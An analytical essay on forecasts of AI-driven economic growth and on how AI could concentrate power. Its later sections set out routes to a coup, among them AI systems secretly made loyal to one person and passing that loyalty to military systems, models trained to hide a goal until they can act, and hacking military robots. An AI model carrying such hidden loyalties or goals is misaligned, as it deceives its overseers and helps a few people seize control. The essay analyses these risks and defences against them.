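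In their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not be enough to cause it. Even after a software takeoff, dramatic growth could therefore depend on robots that automate physical production.

### Why past growth depended on new automation

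Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how far automation had already gone. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that an industry already needed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. For American private business, the machines' share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

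A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti's equation for productivity growth is

g = h + sd

Here h is mainly how fast people improve at their tasks, s is now the share of income that goes to machines, and d is how much faster machines improve than people. For private business, h is about −0.1 percent a year, s averages 0.35 and d is 3.6 percentage points, which gives growth of about 1.2 percent. The estimate of h excludes the gains from more schooling, which makes a value near zero more plausible. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, would write much better essays than graduates did in 1950.

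Suppose firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the same rate. Their output would have become so cheap that s, and with it the term sd, would have fallen almost to zero. This is why the freeze removes 87 percent of productivity growth. Over 73 years, productivity would have risen by about an eighth instead of more than doubling.

The exact figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57 percent. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, d falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no loss figure for that case. They plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times.

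### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. In the March 2026 version, they ran it with two sets of assumptions.

If automation continues as it has in private business, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this second scenario, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

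Charles Jones presented revised simulations in May 2026. Growth in the fast scenario, which he now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reached 13 percent by 2040. The slow scenario changed very little. A revision this large within two months is a reason not to take the exact numbers seriously, but the contrast between the scenarios remained.

The slow scenario is also less tame than it looks. In the model, a single number, Φ, measures how strongly growth feeds back into more growth. Above one, growth explodes. Below one, it settles at

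Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 percent a year. The slow scenario has a Φ of 0.95, so growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.90, it would settle at 9 percent. The approach takes so long that this hardly affects the forecast for 2075, but nobody could measure Φ well enough to know which long-run future the model implies.

Φ also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* questions the evidence on this rate from studies of individual products. Each existing product may become harder to improve, but entrepreneurs can replace it with a new one. Diminishing returns for the whole economy could then be weaker than these studies imply.

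### Which tasks does growth need?

The falling share of income that goes to computers is good evidence that output needs many essential tasks. But a task can be valuable without holding back growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work is supplementary because the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples.

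In Restrepo's model, AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and output grows as fast as computing power. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but these don't slow growth. Wages stay above zero because replacing a worker uses computing power that could do something else, but labor's share of income falls towards zero.

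This is a good reply to people who cite professional athletes as evidence for slow growth. It is less helpful about timing, because Restrepo describes where the economy ends up but not when it gets there. It is also uncertain which work counts as supplementary. Restrepo includes judicial work, but a power company can wait years for a court to decide whether it may build a plant.

In Restrepo's model, economic growth never explodes, even when AI does all the science, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy built chips faster, and better science improved them, computing power would grow at an accelerating rate. The model's result of steady growth rather than an explosion therefore depends largely on this assumption about chips.

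### How long will those tasks need people?

Physical tasks are the most likely to resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds to Restrepo's model the observation that moving and handling objects is often harder to automate than mathematics. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers may keep a fixed share of income forever, but if the task is merely expensive to automate, they keep that share only until computing becomes plentiful enough.

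In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing capacity grows by 22 percent a year, machines take over the physical work about 80 years after the cognitive work. But the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the gap would be 13 or 14 years. Such growth may not last that long, but better algorithms would also reduce the computing each task needs.

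Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects the gap to be much shorter. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night, for at least several decades. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030, AI and robots will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. He expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with energy a more important bottleneck than labor.

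McCluskey's main argument is that AI changed about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that extends old trends. The evidence about robots is weaker. McCluskey points to METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks and argues that the pattern will extend to physical work, but METR's trend does not measure how well robots do physical work such as wiring a house.

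Jones and Tonetti's equations show what a forecast of 30 percent requires. If machines' share of income is stable, output per worker grows by roughly

0.5 + x/(1 − σ)

percent a year. Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and 0.5 is how fast people improve. The table uses their σ of 0.3 and starts from the 19 percent of tasks that people still did in 2023.

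| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth in output per worker | Time until people do only 1 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the past average) | 2.9% | About 170 years |
| 4% | 6.2% | 74 years |
| 10% | 15% | 29 years |
| 20% | 29% | 15 years |

The growth rate in the top row is higher than the actual rate because it leaves out a small drag from other causes, which Jones and Tonetti expect to fade. For 30 percent growth, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the past pace.

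There would also have to be enough of them. If factories built a million capable robots in 2030 and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, which still fits McCluskey's date of 2040. But annual production would by then have to be 64 times its 2030 level, and the factories would need enough metal, motors and electricity to build that many robots.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

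The most disputable premise is that substitutes for the slow tasks will take a long time to arrive. In their 2025 slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues quote the opposite view, that once AI can do AI research, automated engineers will solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so AI research in the model cannot advance faster than research on tractors or houses. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. They could do some of the work that now depends on people, who improve slowly, but they would help little with manual tasks.

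*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models different kinds of research separately. In the model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Links between sectors can make progress accelerate even when no single feedback loop could sustain it. As a simplified example, suppose each doubling of AI research effort improves software enough to supply 80 percent of the next doubling. On its own, this loop slows down. But if better software also speeds up chip research, and the extra output pays for more experiments, these effects might supply another 30 percent. The total is then 110 percent, so progress accelerates.

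In their simulation, which they call simple, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research tasks in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years of the point when AI can do all software research. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree, because growth also explodes in their own fast scenario. The two teams disagree more about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks than about economic theory.

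AI could help with some of this by writing control software for robots, designing cheaper motors and finding better ways to build houses. But each new design has to work in the physical world, and many need customers and permits. An AI-designed drug such as rentosertib still needs a year-long trial, and a new type of power plant would presumably need years of testing.

Competition might also weaken the incentive to attempt radical inventions. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields but also helps rivals replace each invention sooner. When AI does enough of the research, firms may therefore switch to safer, smaller improvements. The paper also cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly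 5 percent. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so the narrower range is the more interesting finding.

### Fast software, slow economy

A software takeoff could transform AI within a year or two yet raise national income only modestly at first. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if software became free and unlimited, total output would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution of one-half, and by less with their preferred value of 0.3.

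They also consider unlimited AI for all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. That calculation assumes that the displaced workers do nothing and everyone else's work stays the same. If the displaced workers all moved into physical jobs, which account for another third of the economy, and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent.

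If the economy took ten years to adjust, a gain of 48 percent would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth. Growth would then be about 6 percent a year, roughly three times the American average since 1870. That would be very fast for a rich country, but someone who expects the economy to double every year could still call it a "slow takeoff". The estimate leaves out what the AI might invent, so it is a poor guide to the years after the adjustment.

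The two takeoffs would also affect each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which higher output pays for more chips and data, which relieves the shortages that hold back AI research. While AI spending is a small share of the economy, developers can get these resources by increasing that share. If AI spending were 2 percent of output, it could grow tenfold by rising to 20 percent, but it could not grow tenfold again unless the economy grew too. Slow economic growth might therefore do little to restrain a software takeoff at first but restrain it much more later.

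### Growth so far and the record of forecasts

There is little sign of an economic takeoff yet. Noah Smith noted in 2026 that employment and productivity still looked fairly ordinary. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $100 billion in July, about a third of one percent of American output of roughly $30 trillion a year.

Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts with growth above 4 percent, so today's ordinary growth is some evidence against the idea that it describes the current economy. Ordinary growth today is much weaker evidence about the 2030s. In their slow scenario, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which some tasks always need people, so national statistics could give little warning of which future is coming.

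Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Benjamin Todd, who made the revenue estimate, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters also underestimated the two companies' revenue. They expected it to reach an annualized $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed that figure months early.

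Forecasts about AI's effects on jobs and industries have often predicted change too soon. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that their pay has risen, because they do much more than read scans. Self-driving cars succeeded in a desert race in 2005, but developing them has taken more than 20 years since then.

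This record is a good reason to doubt that machines will keep taking over only 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, since that rate depends partly on what AI can do. It is a much weaker reason to change the elasticity of substitution, which is not a measure of AI's abilities. Raising the automation rate to 4 percent, the rate in the computer industry, makes growth explosive in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, but the explosion still takes decades.

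## What the caps imply for concentration of power

Even if the whole economy grows slowly, one company or country could still pull far ahead of the others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The argument that AI could give somebody such an advantage has four premises:

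1. One actor gains a large lead in AI.
2. The lead lasts.
3. The actor turns it into wealth or force faster than others can respond.
4. Wealth or force gives the actor control that others cannot undo.

The research group Forethought has developed two versions of this argument. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a peaceful route, in which the leading country's economy grows so large that the others hardly matter.

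The last premise needs its own support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not necessarily permanent, so anyone who predicts permanent control has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

### How long does a lead last?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the best private ones is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of that time.

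| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) warns that a single number hides differences between abilities. The lag in hacking is longer than the overall lag, and hacking is more useful for seizing power than most other skills. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, which developers use internally for months before release, so the leader's real head start is longer.

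Existing AI abilities spread quickly because they become cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million with today's best AI would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after.

But Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading companies' models get cheaper too. Falling prices therefore help a hospital that needs a good diagnosis more than they help an army whose opponent has better AI.

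The same lag could also matter more. If AI progress became ten times as fast and rivals still needed four months to copy each advance, they would be behind by 40 months of progress at today's pace. The lead would stay small only if copying sped up as well.

Chips are harder to copy than software, so a country that can reproduce every American algorithm may still be unable to run as many copies of an AI model as the United States can. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

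No single developer has most of the world's chips, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink, for good reasons: costs are rising, automated research could let one project get far ahead of the others, and governments might merge projects for security. But an OECD policy brief finds that the market for general-purpose AI models has been dynamic over the past three years. The OECD sees more persistent risks to competition elsewhere in the supply chain.

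### Can a small lead compound?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models a leader and a follower. The follower tends to catch up by copying. But better AI gets used more widely, and wider use shows the leader how to improve it. In the simplest version, the lead compounds if

βρ > fg

Here f is the rate at which the gap in AI quality would fade by itself, and g is the corresponding rate for the gap in how widely each side uses AI. Wider use improves quality with strength β, and higher quality increases use with strength ρ.

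Suppose both gaps would fade on their own by about a fifth each year, so f and g are both 0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead grows even though the follower keeps copying. In a software takeoff, the gap in quality grows by itself, so f is negative and the lead always compounds.

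In Sytsma's simulations, the lead faded in about 20 percent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. Slow investment delayed the divergence but did not usually prevent it.

These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma assumed that the rate at which a quality gap changes by itself is distributed uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, where a positive rate means that the gap widens itself. About 62 percent of the runs therefore had a self-reinforcing lead by assumption, and those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Nearly all the other 100-fold gaps came from leaders that reinvested their income in computing hardware. In the model, a lead can therefore compound without a software takeoff, but it rarely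 becomes extreme.

The model also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labor, which removes most of the weak links. Sytsma argues that relaxing this assumption would change the timing more than the possibility of dominance, but timing determines whether others can respond. A 100-fold gap in 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In Jones and Tonetti's growth equation, machines in the leading country would have to take over about 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year to produce that gap, even if the follower did not grow at all.

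The follower can also take countermeasures. Sytsma simulated a package of them, such as restricting the leader's supply of chips, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the cases without a self-reinforcing lead in AI, but in only 6 percent of the cases with one.

### From trading profits to power

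Suppose a company wants to use AI trading profits to gain control of the world. If its AI forecast American share prices perfectly, the company might make $250 billion a year, the upper estimate from the model of noise trading. Forethought estimates that the rest of the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Buying all of it at today's prices would take 1,600 years of trading profits, and the owners would raise their prices long before then.

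The company could make more by selling software, legal advice and advertising. If that brought in a profit of $2 trillion a year, buying the world's capital would still take 200 years. The company would also depend on customers who can switch to a rival and on governments that can tax it, regulate it or break it up. A company that rich could have enormous political influence, but it would attract attention well before it owned most of the economy.

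The company might then buy television stations and newspapers, but it would still face inattentive audiences and rival campaigns. It would probably have more success influencing obscure rules that only a few officials decide. Even then, it would not control the government. Civil servants could delay its orders, leak them to the press or follow them so literally that they failed.

Every step so far depends on people who can refuse. The company could rely on fewer of them by building its own factories and robots, but it would then face the physical limits. In Forethought's example, a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and uses it to build more. It needs about nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world. If each doubling takes a month, that is about nine months, perhaps before a rival catches up in AI.

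Forethought estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double, which would stretch the plan to nine years. It later added that faster doubling looks more plausible if a software takeoff comes first. Either way, the government would have to tolerate a private company gaining the industrial capacity to build an army.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country has advantages that a company lacks, including its own laws and armed forces. Forethought's argument starts from the possibility that, with AI and robots, growth will speed up as an economy gets larger. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, output after t years is

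Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. Under this equation, the larger one pulls away. The table shows what happens to a country that starts with 60 percent of world output, if the rest of the world forms a single trading bloc and follows the same equation.

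| Growth in the leader's output | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 2-fold | 67% |
| 10-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 98% |

The leading country needs to start with more than half of world output, or the rest of the world outgrows it. America has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise America's share above half, and notes that America and its allies together already produce more than half.

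Trade makes the plan harder. No country can make every part of an advanced chip by itself, so a leading country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate other countries' industries. It could accept a temporary loss or cut its trade ties gradually, so trade is a smaller obstacle for a patient government than for one facing an election next year.

The better objection is that other countries would copy the new technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories make better products. An American AI company might teach a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners might keep most of the gain.

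Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. America already restricts exports of AI chips, but banning most foreign sales of AI would cost its companies a lot of money. A dictator could impose such a ban more easily than an elected government could.

A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied its technology. But it would first need a huge space industry, which could take decades to build if growth is slow.

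### The owners of scarce inputs

Caps on the return to intelligence may not spread power, even though they force the AI developer to share its gains with whoever supplies the missing input. That input is a weak link, and as Jones points out, weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. The two-task production function shows how large those returns can be. In the table, the elasticity of substitution is one-half, the supply of the slow input is fixed, and competition sets the prices.

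| Amount of thinking | Output | Paid for thinking | Paid for the slow input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.96 |

When thinking becomes 100 times as plentiful, output almost doubles, but the owners of the slow input receive nearly four times as much as before. The suppliers of thinking earn much less in total because its price falls so far. If one company controlled all the thinking, it could restrict the supply and keep more of the gain.

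Whether the caps concentrate power depends on who owns the slow input. If it is nursing or electrical work, millions of people share the gain. If it is a machine that only one company can make, the gain goes to a few shareholders, and the company's home government can decide who gets the machine. Jones's example is ASML, whose machines are used to make advanced computer chips.

AI already has some owners like this. Epoch AI reports that most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia's chips, which have relatively high profit margins. Its *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and that servers make up 60 percent of its total cost of ownership. Chip suppliers can therefore collect a large part of what AI developers spend.

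Power companies, owners of medical records, and agencies that grant licenses could be in a similar position. An official who can approve or block a power plant needs no special intelligence to influence an AI company that is short of electricity.

A company can earn high returns without gaining control. ASML, for example, needs customers, suppliers and export permits, and a very high price gives everyone a reason to look for a substitute. But inputs that take a long time to build can also prolong an existing leader's advantage, even though they slow its growth. If a chip factory takes four years to build, a company that already has enough chips may be safe from new competitors for four years.

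### Replacing the people who can refuse

A coup needs far fewer willing participants than a market takeover. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening. But even a few battalions contain many people who might refuse or warn someone. If each person needed for a plot had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be 0.6 percent with 100 people, 36 percent with 20 and 77 percent with five.

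A real soldier is more likely to join a plot that others seem to support, so soldiers' decisions are not independent. This dependence can help a coup once it is under way, but it also protects stable democracies, where soldiers usually expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution.

AI could remove the need for their consent in three ways:

- A president or general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only one person.
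- The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to that person, and have them pass the loyalty on to the military systems they help to design.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a coup or take over military robots by hacking.

The secret loyalty is the most speculative of these. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought said in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Better AI could also improve the tests for secret loyalties, though the tests would be weakest if the company that built the system had much better AI than the inspectors.

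Physical limits still delay a coup that relies on robot soldiers, because somebody has to build the robots and persuade an army to use them. Forethought's argument requires AI and robots much more capable than today's, but not enough of them to replace every worker or soldier in the country. A force large enough to capture a few buildings and deter everyone else could be a tiny part of the economy.

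A government can also use AI to replace officials without needing robots. AI could read citizens' messages, choose whom to investigate and write censorship orders, work that once needed thousands of clerks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that automating important state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize or keep power.

Rose Hadshar of Forethought thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, Zershaaneh Qureshi reports. Elections and courts might continue while a small group with a vast AI workforce gets around them. Court cases can take years, so a government that makes thousands of decisions a day could carry out many of them before a judge rules on any.

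Weak links offer some protection after a coup. As long as power stations, hospitals and ports need human workers, those workers can strike. A ruler can threaten them, as dictators do now, but cannot easily do without them. If AI and robots could do every essential task, a strike would do the ruler little harm, and even close allies would be replaceable.

A country can preserve the need for consent in other ways. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. A country would have to adopt these rules before it deploys the systems, since a leader who already controls a loyal robot army has little reason to accept them.

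### Which kinds of concentration do the caps affect?

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* distinguishes economic and political dominance from control by force and control over what people know. The caps affect these kinds of power very differently.

| Route to power | Effect of the caps | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company buys most of the economy with trading profits | Much less likely | Prices move, and owners can refuse to sell |
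| A country quickly outgrows the rest | Less likely while growth needs scarce physical inputs | Building takes time, and others can copy |
| One actor persuades most of the public | Less likely while people have other sources | Attention is scarce, and rivals reply |
| A small group wins over a few important officials | Little effect | Very few people have to listen |
| A leader seizes power with loyal AI forces | Delayed, then little effect | The forces no longer need to consent |
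| Owners of chips, energy, data or licenses gain influence | More likely | Scarcity raises what they can demand |

The judgments about companies and countries assume that people can still refuse a sale or copy an invention. That assumption would fail after a successful coup, because a dictator could confiscate factories instead of buying them and forbid exports that would help other countries catch up. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* predicts that concentrated power will reinforce itself, since those who have it can use their AI to keep it. A group that could never have bought control of the economy might gain it by seizing the state first.
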